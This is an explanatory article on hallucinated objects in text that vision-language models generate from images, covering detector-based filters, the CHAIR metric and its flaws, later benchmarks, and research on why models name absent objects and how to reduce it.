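# Hallucinated entities in text generated from images, and filtering them before output

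## Grounded text, concept detectors and the check between them

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and writes text. People use these models to caption photographs, answer questions about pictures and make up stories from them. The writing is usually fluent, but it sometimes names a person or an object that is not in the picture. Researchers call this hallucination, and they now use the word for nearly any mismatch between text and image. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, applies it to any text that is inaccurate or inconsistent with the image.

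Hallucination is easiest to define for entities, the people, objects and other things that a text names. An entity is grounded when the input, here an image, supports it. It is hallucinated when the text presents it as part of the image but the image does not contain it. One common remedy is a filter, which compares the entities in the text with the output of a separate vision model and deletes or rewrites those without support before the text reaches the reader. Filters remove errors, but they also remove entities that are in the image and that the vision model failed to find. In a story, they can also remove entities that the task called for.

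### How a model turns an image into text

Most vision-language models consist of an image encoder, a connector and a large language model, a design that *Vision Inference Former* (2026) calls prevalent. The encoder divides the image into squares called patches and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each. In Gemma 3, an open model from Google, the image measures 896 by 896 pixels and each patch 14 by 14, which gives 4,096 patches, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Averaging then shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, so the language model receives 256 "visual tokens". These are vectors that take the place of ordinary tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes, usually words or parts of words. Each visual token covers a square 56 pixels wide, so a thin object such as a leash shares its tokens with whatever lies around it.

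The connector is usually small and converts the encoder's vectors into vectors that the language model can take as input. In Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba, it is a two-layer neural network that also merges each two-by-two block of visual features into one token. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a first training phase that updates only the connector and keeps the encoder and the language model frozen. The language model has already learned to write before this phase, when it first receives images. Later training updates all three parts together.

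It writes one token at a time. At step *t* it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

p(oₜ | o₁, …, oₜ₋₁, Z)

Here Z is the sequence of visual tokens and instruction tokens, and o₁ to oₜ₋₁ are the tokens written so far. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The image and the earlier tokens both affect these probabilities, but no step compares a finished noun with the image, so the same calculation can name an object whether or not it is there.

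### Errors and inventions

*HalLoc* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2025), a dataset of about 156,000 texts with labels on individual words, separates hallucinations into four types. An object error names something that is not in the image. An attribute error gives a single object a wrong property, such as a color, position or action. A relation error misstates the relation between two objects. A scene error is a wrong statement about the weather or the place. *GLSim* (2025) gives examples of attribute and relation errors: "a red car" when the car is blue, and a cat sitting on a table when it is under the table.

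A check on entities catches few errors in attributes and relations. If a caption mentions a red car and the photo shows a blue one, the car passes the check. Much of the research still focuses on objects, and *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* gives the practical reason that objects in captions have the clearest ground-truth labels.

Stories complicate matters, because they need invention: content absent from the input that the task permits or wants, such as a character's name or motive. Take a made-up case. A photo, shot on a dry day, shows a dog, a ball and a leash half hidden behind the dog. A model with instructions to write a three-sentence story produces this:

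> The dog tore after the ball with its leash trailing behind. Rain had begun to fall. Nobody had thrown the ball that far since Grandmother died.

The photo contains neither rain nor a grandmother, so in a caption both would be hallucinated entities. In a story, only the rain is clearly an error. The second sentence places it in the moment the photo shows, and a reader who can see the picture will notice the mistake. The third sentence mentions the grandmother to explain why the throw matters, without placing her in the picture, and a request for a story invites that kind of invention. Whether an absent thing counts as an error therefore depends on the task and on how the sentence presents it, which the image alone cannot settle. Some cases are unclear even then. If the story had said the grandmother was watching from a porch, she might have been just outside the frame.

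### Three kinds of detector

The second vision model in a filter is a concept detector, which returns labels for what an image contains, each with a score. The oldest kind uses a fixed list of classes. *CoLLaVO* (2024) lists all 80 object classes in COCO, a widely used collection of photographs with labelled objects. These include person, dog and sports ball, but a detector trained on them cannot return "leash" or "rain" because neither is on the list. *Spatial Reasoning in Foundation Models* (2025) notes that adding a class to an early detector meant retraining it.

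A short list of object classes also needs a dictionary that links everyday words to them, since few people write "sports ball" when they mean a ball. For *Neural Baby Talk* (2018), a captioning system that fills the slots of a sentence with a detector's labels, the researchers took the 200 words closest to each COCO class in a word embedding and reviewed them all by hand. They ended up with 413 words, including "child" and "baker" for the person class.

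Tagging models have a much larger vocabulary. In *Recognize Anything*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023) parsed 14 million sentences into tags, selected 6,449 by hand from the 10,000 most frequent, and merged synonyms to leave 4,585. The tags cover scenes, attributes and actions as well as objects, but they apply to the whole image and carry no location. On the 80 COCO classes, the largest version of the model reached a precision of 82.9% (the share of its labels that were right) and a recall of 66.4% (the share of the correct labels that it returned). A filter that relied on it at that setting would have lacked support for about a third of the correct labels.

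An open-vocabulary detector searches an image for any phrase it is given and returns boxes with scores. *Simple Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Vision Transformers* (Minderer, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2022) describes one such detector, OWL-ViT. Its text encoder turns the phrase into a vector, and its image encoder produces a vector and a box for each position in the image. Each box's score reflects how well its vector matches the phrase's vector. OWL-ViT acts as a fixed-list detector when it is given the 80 COCO names as phrases.

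SAM 3, a more recent model from Meta (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), takes short noun phrases such as "yellow school bus" as input. Its final score is the product of two scores, one for whether the concept occurs anywhere in the image and one for whether a particular region matches it.

This is convenient for a filter, since every entity in the text can serve as a query. But the score depends on the wording. *LexiDet-OVD* (Thakur and Singhal, 2026) shows a photo in which OWL-ViT draws the same box around the same person for "person" and "human", but with scores of 0.199 and 0.087. A filter with a threshold of 0.10 would therefore accept "person" and reject "human". Across four detectors and two sets of photos, the best and worst of several equivalent wordings differed by about 5 to almost 30 points in average precision, a standard accuracy score. The choice of detector clearly matters,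 since the gap for OWLv2, the successor to OWL-ViT, was near the low end of that range on both sets.

Detectors can also miss partly concealed objects. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) reports that SAM 3 can locate concepts such as camouflaged objects internally while its presence score suppresses the detection. It could easily miss a half-hidden leash for the same reason.

### The basic check

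A program extracts the entities from the text. It normalises synonyms, so that "puppy" and "dog" count as one entity, and compares the entities with the detector's output. Then it deletes, rewrites or keeps each one.

In symbols, let C be the set of normalised entities in the text, and D the set of entities that the detector supports, meaning those that score at or above some threshold. The rejected entities are the set difference

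R = C ∖ D

that is, everything in C that is not in D. The supported ones are K = C ∩ D. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models*, define the rejected set of their filter in this way, while warning that a detector is "not an infallible fact judge".

The filter needs a separate rule for words outside the detector's vocabulary. For example, the COCO list doesn't include "leash" or "rain". Regardless of what the photo shows, a program that extracts only words on the list will leave both in the text, while one that extracts every noun and deletes those not on the list will remove both.

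A system can delete a rejected entity or keep it with a warning. Deletion is simple but can leave a broken sentence. A warning suits doubtful cases, and Park and colleagues favor graded scores partly because such scores let a system warn the reader without discarding the content.

Rewriting the text is the more ambitious option. *Woodpecker* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to list the main objects in a text and write questions about them. An open-vocabulary detector identified which objects were in the image and counted them, and a second vision model answered questions about their attributes. A language model then corrected the text to match the answers.

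Their results show a trade-off between precision and recall that recurs throughout this subject. In one test, they asked four vision-language models six yes-or-no questions about objects in each of 50 images, with half the questions about objects that were absent. When the absent objects were chosen at random, correction raised LLaVA's precision (the share of its "yes" answers that were right) from 87.5% to 95.9%, but lowered its recall (the share of present objects it acknowledged) from 84.0% to 78.7%. For MiniGPT-4, a weaker model, recall rose from 34.7% to 77.3%, because a correction can also turn a wrong "no" into a "yes". All four models had a recall between 77% and 79% after correction, compared with a range of 35% to 95% before, so the detector seems to have determined the final recall far more than the model did.

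### Four outcomes

Suppose a filter that deletes is applied to the dog story, using an open-vocabulary detector with a threshold of 0.10. The leash is mostly out of sight and scores 0.07. Streaks on the lens match "rain" at 0.15. In the table, "true" means only that the thing is in the photo.

| Entity | In the photo | Score | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | yes | 0.62 | keep | true kept |
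| ball | yes | 0.41 | keep | true kept |
| leash | yes | 0.07 | delete | true removed |
| rain | no | 0.15 | keep | false kept |
| grandmother | no | 0.02 | delete | false removed |

The rejected set R is {leash, grandmother}, and the reader gets this:

> The dog tore after the ball. Rain had begun to fall. Nobody had thrown the ball that far.

Two measures describe the change. The entity-level hallucination rate is the share of entities in the text that are not in the photo, |C ∖ T| / |C|, where T is the set of things in the photo and the bars mean the number of members in a set. Coverage, also called recall, is the share of things in the photo that the text mentions, |C ∩ T| / |T|. For the filtered text, K replaces C in both formulas.

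Treated as a caption, the original text names five entities, two of them wrong (40%), and covers all three things in the photo (100%). After filtering, one of the three remaining entities is wrong (33%), and coverage falls to 67%. Some studies instead report the share of texts with at least one wrong entity. CHAIR, a widely used measure for captions, has both a per-entity and a per-text version. The filter doesn't improve the per-text score here, because the text still wrongly mentions rain. Deletion also can't raise coverage, because K contains only entities from C.

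No threshold keeps the leash and removes the rain, because the rain scored higher. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 restores the leash and brings coverage back to 100%, but the rain remains. Raising it to 0.20 removes the rain and reduces the rate to zero, but the leash is still missing.

These calculations count the grandmother as an error. If the task was to write a story, she is an invention rather than an error, so the original has one hallucinated entity in five (20%) and the filtered version has one in three (33%). The filter has then raised the hallucination rate and removed the one clause that gave the story a point.

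A better detector would fix only part of this problem. With a perfect detector, the filter would keep the leash and delete the rain, giving a hallucination rate of zero and full coverage, but it would still delete the grandmother because she is not in the photo. To keep her, the filter also needs information about whether the sentence claims she is in the photo, which no detector provides.

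## Counting absent objects in captions: the CHAIR measure

CHAIR, the usual measure of object hallucination, dates from 2018, when captioning systems were much smaller and wrote one short sentence per photo. Researchers then judged a caption mainly by how closely it matched human-written captions for the same photo. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) showed how misleading this could be. In one example, a photo shows a woman talking on a cell phone. One system wrote that she was sitting on a bench, which the photo does not contain, while another mentioned only the woman and the phone. The caption with the bench scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to human captions, and the correct one scored 0.54.

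CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) checks only which objects a caption names, regardless of how the caption is worded.

### How CHAIR works

CHAIR covers the 80 object classes of COCO. A program splits the caption into words, turns plurals into singulars and looks up each word in a list of synonyms based on the one from Neural Baby Talk, so that "player" counts as a person. It handles two-word names separately so that a hot dog doesn't count as a dog. It ignores words that are not on the list.

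CHAIR also requires a list of the objects in the photo. COCO offers two sources for this: labels that annotators attached to outlined objects, and captions that people wrote. An object counts as present if it appears in either. Rohrbach and colleagues used both because each source omits some objects, so using only one led to too many hallucinations being counted. The labels cover dining tables but not coffee tables or side tables, though people call all of these "table". Human captions often leave out objects that the labels include.

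If L is the set of labelled objects and H the set of objects in the human captions, the ground truth is T = L ∪ H, everything that is in at least one of them. CHAIR then has two versions:

CHAIRᵢ = (mentions of objects not in T) / (all mentions of objects)

CHAIRₛ = (captions with at least one such mention) / (all captions)

The *i* stands for instance and the *s* for sentence. In 2018 a caption was a single sentence of about nine words. Captions now often have several sentences, and researchers apply CHAIRₛ to the whole caption.

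Here are three invented captions, each for a different photo:

| Caption | Objects in the photo | Objects the program finds | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boy throws a frisbee to a puppy. | person, frisbee, dog | person, frisbee, dog | 0 |
| A cat sleeps on a couch beside a laptop and a book. | cat, couch | cat, couch, laptop, book | 2 |
| A woman in a red coat waits on a bench. | person, bench | person, bench | 0 |

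The program finds nine mentions, two of them wrong, so CHAIRᵢ is 2/9, or 22%. One of the three captions contains an error, so CHAIRₛ is 33%. If the laptop and the book had been in different captions, CHAIRᵢ would be the same but CHAIRₛ would double to 67%. The program doesn't count the coat because COCO has no class for coats.

### Which systems hallucinated most

Rohrbach and colleagues applied CHAIR to the leading captioning systems of the time. The table gives results for ordinary training, in which a system learns to predict the next word of human captions, and for a further method that directly rewards a high CIDEr score.

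| System | CIDEr, ordinary training | CHAIRₛ | CIDEr, rewarded for CIDEr | CHAIRₛ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 17.7% | 93.0 | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 15.4% | 103.9 | 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 10.8% | 106.7 | 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 8.4% | 117.2 | 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 8.3% | 120.6 | 10.4% |
| Neural Baby Talk | 105.1 | 7.4% | – | – |

LRCN and FC, which hallucinated most, work from a summary of the whole image, while the others can give different weights to different regions. Neural Baby Talk hallucinated least, although it was the system that added the bench. It had an advantage in this test because its detector was trained on the same COCO classes that CHAIR counts.

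Systems with higher CIDEr scores usually hallucinated less, but there were exceptions. Neural Baby Talk, for example, hallucinated less than TopDown-BB despite a lower CIDEr score. When the researchers trained TopDown with CIDEr as the reward, its score rose by almost 10 points, but the share of its captions with an absent object also rose, from 8.4% to 13.6%. They suspect that CIDEr penalises a wrong object too little, since a caption can make up for it by matching the human captions elsewhere. They also linked many of the errors to language priors, a model's expectations about the next word based only on text patterns.

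Adding CHAIR to the older scores made them match human judgments slightly better. Crowd workers rated captions from five systems for 500 images on a scale from 1 to 5. The correlation between CIDEr and these ratings rose from 0.28 to 0.32 when the researchers added CHAIR, so even the combined score predicted people's preferences only weakly.

The researchers also tested a version of TopDown that could not name any COCO object absent from the photo. In effect, this was an error-free filter for the 80 classes, applied as the system wrote. For a photo of an animal on the ground with a frisbee, the original system wrongly called the animal a cat but mentioned the frisbee. The restricted system wrote about "a black and white animal laying on the ground" and left the frisbee out. Across the test, the words after the blocked one differed 47.3% of the time. Blocking a wrong object can therefore make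 the system omit a correct one later in the sentence, even when the filter makes no mistakes.

### Where CHAIR miscounts

The program matches words without regard to context, and "orange" is the best-known example of the errors this causes. COCO has a class for the fruit, so an orange shirt in a caption can count as a hallucinated orange. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* reports that Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-8B seemed to hallucinate oranges frequently. When the researchers read the captions, they found that "orange" referred to the color, so they excluded the word from their main analyses. The effect on a small sample can be large. If the woman in the example above wore an orange coat instead of a red one, CHAIRᵢ would rise from 22% to 30% and CHAIRₛ from 33% to 67%.

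The same paper lists other mistakes of this kind. A caption for a photo of an empty park might say that it looks like a great place for people to enjoy the afternoon, and CHAIR would count the people as hallucinated. It would also count a cat as hallucinated if the caption mentioned one only when quoting the words printed on a shirt. CHAIR also misses errors in number. If a photo shows one person and the caption describes two, the program finds the person class in both and reports no error.

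In *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2024) used LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model from 2023, to describe 500 COCO images. They checked by hand the objects that CHAIR had marked as hallucinated, and judged more than 55% of these labels to be wrong. Some errors came from the word matching. CHAIR matched "passenger seat" to a passenger and "toilet bowl" to a bowl, and it counted a car in a caption that said there were no cars. In other cases the object was in the photo but missing from the ground truth, such as a laptop's keyboard, a small traffic light or the table everything stood on.

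Both problems get worse as captions get longer. Detailed captions contain more words that mention an object without claiming it is there. Their later parts also cover smaller objects, which the annotators were more likely to skip. CHAIR can therefore give a model a worse score for describing a photo more thoroughly. The 55% figure needs some caution because Feng and colleagues were arguing for their own method of writing detailed captions and had an interest in the result. They also examined only the objects that CHAIR had flagged, so their check could not reveal errors that CHAIR had missed.

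CHAIR misses many hallucinated objects because it doesn't count anything outside its 80 classes. A caption could say that the woman on the bench is playing a guitar that isn't in the photo, and neither score would change. CHAIR also misses errors when its synonym list groups different things together. "Duck" and "goose" both count as "bird", so a caption that calls a goose a duck isn't marked wrong.

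CHAIRₛ also depends heavily on caption length, even when the program makes no mistakes. Suppose each mention has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A caption with three mentions then contains an error with probability 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. With twelve mentions, the probability rises to 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, even though the model is equally reliable per mention.

Finally, CHAIR does not measure how many of the objects in an image a caption mentions, so a caption that names only one obvious object can get a perfect score. This is a problem when developers train a model to improve its CHAIR score, because the model can succeed by naming fewer objects, as Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*.

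### Measures with a wider vocabulary

Later measures replace the word list with a language model. *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations* (Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues, 2023) describes one such measure, OpenCHAIR. To build its test set, one language model wrote captions on varied subjects, and an image generator made a picture from each caption. The set has about 5,000 pictures and some 2,400 types of object, including pearls, corkscrews and wheelchairs. To score a captioning system, a program extracts the concrete nouns from the system's caption for each picture. For each noun, a language model then answers whether an image with the original caption would contain that object. The hallucination rate is the share of "no" answers.

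The researchers compared more than 400 verdicts from each measure with their own judgment. They used balanced accuracy, which gives present and hallucinated objects equal weight although hallucinated ones are much rarer. Across four captioning systems, OpenCHAIR scored 93% to 95% and CHAIR scored 77% to 90%. The two measures ran on different images, so the comparison is rough.

OpenCHAIR doesn't solve the problem of incomplete ground truth. An image generator often adds things that the original caption never mentioned, and when a system correctly names one of them, the judge answers "no". *AdaIAT* (2026), which used 2,000 of the OpenCHAIR images, also let the judge answer "uncertain" and left those objects out of the rate. This keeps some correctly named objects from being counted as hallucinations, but it also excludes the hardest cases from the score.

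Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *ALOHa*, kept real photos and replaced CHAIR's yes-or-no verdict with a degree of similarity. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model extracts the visible objects from the caption and from the human reference captions. A detector adds the objects that it finds in the photo to the reference set.
2. The method treats hedged language leniently. If a caption mentions "a fork or knife", one of the two is enough, and an object that is only "possibly" there carries no penalty.
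3. A text model converts each object's name into a vector, and an algorithm pairs the caption's objects with reference objects so that the total similarity is as high as possible.

Each object's score is its similarity to the object it is paired with. If the photo shows a dog, "wolf" scores higher than "potato". The caption's score is the lowest of its objects' scores, so several correct objects can't make up for a wrong one.

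CHAIR, which uses a fixed list of objects, did better than ALOHa on objects in the list and much worse on others. On a test set made by swapping COCO objects in captions for similar ones, CHAIR found the swapped object in 79% of cases and ALOHa in 40%. On a similar set with objects from outside COCO, CHAIR found it in 14% and ALOHa in 45%. Neither did well on real captions in which experts had marked the errors, some of which concerned actions or relations instead of objects. Among the captions with errors, ALOHa located the error in 20% and CHAIR in 7%.

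### Adding coverage

The wider vocabularies still leave out omissions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, dealt with these by having annotators list all visible objects in 1,004 images, including backgrounds such as floors and carpets. The annotators also listed objects that were absent but that a model might well imagine from the scene. With prompts to describe each image, the benchmark yields four scores. Let C be the set of objects in the description, A the annotated objects and I the absent but tempting ones:

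- CHAIR = 1 − |C ∩ A| / |C|, the share of named objects that are wrong
- Cover = |C ∩ A| / |A|, which is coverage with the annotators' list as the ground truth
- Hal, the share of descriptions with at least one wrong object
- Cog = |C ∩ I| / |C|, the share of named objects that are on the list of tempting ones

The benchmark averages each score over all the images. The annotators' long lists mean that fewer real objects count as errors, but the vocabulary is still limited. The program discards any noun that appears nowhere in the benchmark's annotations. This is meant to exclude words such as "picture" and "side", but it would also miss an unusual invented object.

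The extra scores can change the ranking of models. The table includes three models from the original study and three results from *SAKED* (2026), which used the same benchmark but omits Cover from its table.

| Model | Year of study | CHAIR | Hal | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 2023 | 4.6% | 30.7% | 67.1% |
| Qwen-VL | 2023 | 5.5% | 23.6% | 49.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 2023 | 7.8% | 36.4% | 51.0% |
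| LLaVA-1.5 | 2026 | 5.5% | 22.4% | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 2026 | 3.7% | 16.1% | – |
| InternVL3 | 2026 | 3.7% | 14.5% | – |

GPT-4V, then OpenAI's best model for images, had the lowest error rate per object. However, more of its descriptions contained at least one error than Qwen-VL's did, probably because it named more objects. Judged by Hal alone, Qwen-VL would seem more reliable, although it left out half of what was in the images. A fair comparison would hold coverage equal, but the 2026 results lack Cover scores. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 made fewer errors than LLaVA-1.5, but they may also have described less.

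### Current models

LLaVA-1.5 appears twice in that table with quite different results on the same benchmark. Results on COCO vary even more. *Beyond Global Editing* (2026) reports that 7.1% of the objects LLaVA-1.5 mentioned were hallucinated. In *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (2026), the rate was 10.0% even with the paper's method for reducing it. Different settings probably explain much of this variation. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) follows a common setup, with 500 random COCO images and the prompt "Describe this image in detail." That paper cut captions off at 140 tokens, while other studies allow several times as many. Comparing models within a study is therefore safer than comparing them across studies.

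*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* allows such a comparison between older and newer open models, with captions of up to 512 tokens. It reports the precision of detecting hallucinations by random guessing, which equals the share of objects that CHAIR marked as hallucinated. That share was 25% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 21% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 15% for Gemma-4-E4B, a small model from Google. These rates are high partly because the study counted each object only once per caption, so a dog mentioned five times counts as one correct object. Qwen3-VL also wrote the longest captions, which leave more room both for real errors and for correct objects that CHAIR marks as hallucinated. The true improvement since 2023 may be larger than these figures suggest.

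*DO-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a different kind of result for the large closed models. The researchers generated 124 scenes that each contained an unexpected object, and removed an expected object from each. Each scene came with ten yes-or-no questions about whether one of the two objects was present. Six of the ten included a hint that pointed to the wrong answer, such as a claim to be certain that the object was absent. Gemini 3 Flash answered 88.5% of the questions correctly, GPT-5.2 85.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 85.2%. LLaVA-1.5-7B did worse than guessing, at 37.7%.

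The three closed models, all of which now have successors, made different kinds of errors. When GPT-5.2 reported that an object was present, it was right 97.6% of the time, but it identified only 80.5% of the objects that were there. Gemini's figures were 90.5% and 92.5%. GPT-5.2 thus tended to miss real objects, while Gemini more often reported absent ones. These figures don't measure how often the models hallucinate in captions, because a model that answers a direct question correctly, even a misleading one, can still mention an object that isn't in the image when it writes a long description.

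Much of the research still tests LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model from 2023. *AdaIAT* used it for its main OpenCHAIR results. *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens*, from November 2026, reports results for LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, another 2023 model, and Nguyen and colleagues built their training method on InstructBLIP. Testing on old models makes it easy to compare a new method with earlier ones, and researchers can inspect and modify these models freely. But a method that removes many errors from LLaVA-1.5 may help a current model much less, because current models make fewer errors and may make different ones.

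## Why a model names objects that are not in the picture

A captioning system may name an absent object because it misread the image, or because that word usually follows the words before it. Rohrbach and colleagues built a test in 2018 to separate these causes. They trained two extra models on COCO, an image model that estimated the probability of each object from the image alone and a language model that ranked candidates for the next word from the preceding words alone. When a captioning system named an absent object, they looked up that word in both models. The image score was the word's probability in the image model. The language score was 1/R, where R is the word's rank among the language model's candidates, so the top candidate scores 1 and the fourth scores 0.25.

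In one example, a system wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a photo without a fork. The image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the language model's top candidates were "fork", "spoon" and "bowl". Since "fork" is only on the language model's list, the error seems to come from a language prior. Comparing the lists doesn't always give such a clear answer. "Bowl" is on both, so a false bowl could have come from either model.

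The researchers then removed parts of the TopDown system step by step, until it worked from a summary of the whole image. The share of captions with an absent object rose from 10.8% to between 14% and 26%. The versions that hallucinated more made errors closer to the language model's predictions, and those that hallucinated less made errors closer to the image model's. During training, one system's errors matched the language model early on and the image model later. Systems seem to rely on language priors when they get little information from the image.

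The words "sitting" and "top" often came before a mention of a dining table that was not in the picture, and "kitchen" often came before a mention of an absent sink. On a test set with pairs of objects that never appeared together in training, the share of TopDown's captions that named an absent object rose from 8.4% to 11.3%.

### From image tokens to the word "fork"

Suppose a current vision-language model has written "A plate of food with broccoli and a" for a similar photo. To choose the next word, the model combines information from the visual tokens, the prompt and the words so far in each of its layers. It does this through attention, which gives every earlier position a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Each layer has several attention heads that compute separate sets of weights. After the last layer, an output layer gives each token in the vocabulary a score called a logit,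 and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

A model describing a picture of a plate is more likely to name a fork that isn't there because forks and plates often occur together in the training text. According to *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025), 67.9% of the objects that LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated were among the five that most often appear with an object it had named correctly. The paper also reports that 98% co-occur with a correctly named object, but this is weak evidence because most common objects appear together somewhere in a large dataset.

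Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, found the same pattern in the logits. For a photo of a person, a bed and a remote control, "TV" and "laptop" scored higher than other objects that weren't in it. They also covered one object with a black patch in each of 500 COCO training images and asked models whether the object was there. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered "no" for only 49.0% of the images. A larger model doesn't necessarily do better. The smallest Qwen2-VL model (2 billion parameters) was right 94.2% of the time, while the largest (72 billion) was right 64.2% of the time.

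When a model expects a fork beside a plate, the image should correct it if there is no fork, but a blurred napkin edge in that spot is weak evidence. Information can also get lost inside the model. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the vectors at each stage, from the image encoder to the last layer, to tell whether an object was present. On images with black patches, the classifiers were at least about 95% accurate at every stage, but the model's own answers were right only 80.8% of the time. They conclude that the bias lies mainly in the output layer. The result shows that the information was still present, but a classifier can detect information that the model barely uses, so it doesn't prove that the output layer is the main source of the bias.

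*NoLan* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument with weaker evidence. On yes-or-no questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly, its image encoder alone was right 83% of the time. However, the reported precision and recall (83.7% and 98.3%) imply that about four in five of these questions were about objects that were present. For absent objects, the encoder would have been right only about 15% of the time. The test therefore shows that the encoder can recognise objects LLaVA misses, but not that it can tell when an object is absent.

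Their comparison of outputs with and without the image is more informative. When LLaVA's answers contained hallucinations, the two probability distributions were more alike, with a divergence of 0.11 compared with 0.28 for correct answers (0 means identical). The proposed remedy gives more weight to whatever the image changes:

adjusted logit = logit with image + (logit with image − logit without image)

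Here is how that would work for the fork, with invented numbers and only three candidate words:

| Word | Logit without image | Change from image | Logit with image | Probability | Adjusted logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fork | 3.0 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 45% | 2.0 | 14% |
| bowl | 1.5 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 27% | 2.5 | 23% |
| carrot | 0.5 | +1.5 | 2.0 | 27% | 3.5 | 63% |

The image lowers the score for "fork", but not enough to overcome the language prior. Counting the image's effect twice makes "carrot" the most likely word. A version of this method raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on yes-or-no questions by up to 6.45 points. The method would strengthen the error if the encoder represented the napkin edge as a fork.

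The model's own earlier words also contribute to these errors. *Countering the Over-Reliance Trap* (2026) reports that a model's outputs with and without the image quickly become more alike as a caption grows. Errors tend to become more frequent later in a caption, although *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026) found fewer in the last quarter than in the first for three of six models.

*Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (Zheng, Qian and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a model names absent objects when it runs out of things it can recognise but keeps writing to make the description complete. For example, a caption that has already covered the plate, the food and the table has little left to mention except what usually goes with them. When the researchers cropped images to about a third of their area, the errors came earlier in the captions. They also came earlier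 when the prompt already contained two sentences about the image and asked for other details, so length alone doesn't explain the errors. Nor are the errors random, since only about 30% of the hallucinated objects appeared in just one of the five responses when the researchers gave five different prompts for each image.

A model may name a fork in a caption and then answer "no" when asked whether the image contains one. In *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025) had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 images and then asked it whether each object it had named was there. It answered "no" about 10% of the time, and three open-vocabulary detectors tended to agree with those answers. At least some errors therefore arise when the model writes the caption rather than when it reads the image.

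A model chooses each word based partly on all the words it has already written, so once it writes "fork", it is more likely to write "knife", even if the picture shows no knife. One hallucinated object can also lead to another. In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues observed captions that wrongly mentioned a cat and then a chair that wasn't there, and others that did the same with a dog and a frisbee.

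### The attention heads behind the errors

If particular parts of a model cause these errors, changing only those parts might remove them. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) tried this on LLaVA-1.5-7B in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*. The model has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers.

The researchers had the model caption 200 COCO images and used CHAIR to label each object as real or hallucinated. Then they ranked the model's attention heads by how much less attention each gave to the image around hallucinated objects than around real ones. Low attention to the image might be a symptom of hallucination rather than a cause, so they also switched off heads one at a time, including some outside the shortlist, and measured how the probability of the hallucinated words changed. They kept the 32 heads with the largest effect, which were spread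 over 19 layers.

The researchers made two changes to these heads. The first was an adapter, a small set of additional weights trained while the original model stayed unchanged. Each training example paired two captions for the same image, one written by a person and the other by the model with a hallucinated object in it. Training raised the probability of the human caption relative to the model's.

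The other change was a penalty during writing. At each step, the program computes *g*, the share of the 32 heads' attention that goes to the image. If *g* is below 0.08, it changes the logit of every word in a list of COCO objects by

10 × (*g* − 0.08)

At *g* = 0.05 the change is −0.3, which reduces the odds of an object word by about a quarter. Even with no attention to the image, the odds fall by only a little more than half. The penalty also applies to every object on the list, so the model becomes less likely to name a plate that is in the picture as well as a fork that is not.

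The table shows the results for 400 other COCO images.

| Version | CHAIRₛ | CHAIRᵢ | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37.0% | 15.6% | 61.1 |
| Penalty only | 31.0% | 14.1% | 62.1 |
| Adapter only | 26.5% | 10.4% | 27.6 |
| Adapter and penalty | 23.0% | 9.6% | 29.6 |

Together, the two changes reduced both error rates by more than a third, but they also cut the average caption from 61.1 to 29.6 words and coverage from 0.78 to 0.70. In one kitchen scene, the new caption omitted a nonexistent oven and kept the refrigerator and sink, but it was shorter and less fluent. The adapter shortened the captions, probably because training favored the short captions that people write for COCO.

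Because CHAIRₛ depends on caption length, the researchers also compared the two versions with a limit of 64 tokens. The modified model reduced CHAIRₛ from 28.0% to 21.5% at this limit, compared with a reduction from 51.3% to 21.5% at 128 tokens. The 64-token limit only partly controls for length, however, because the modified model stopped well before reaching it. It wrote 27.9 words on average, while the original wrote 49.5. The error rate per mention fell only from 10.7% to 9.1% at this limit. Much of the larger improvement in longer captions may therefore come from leaving out the later sentences, where the original model made many of its errors.

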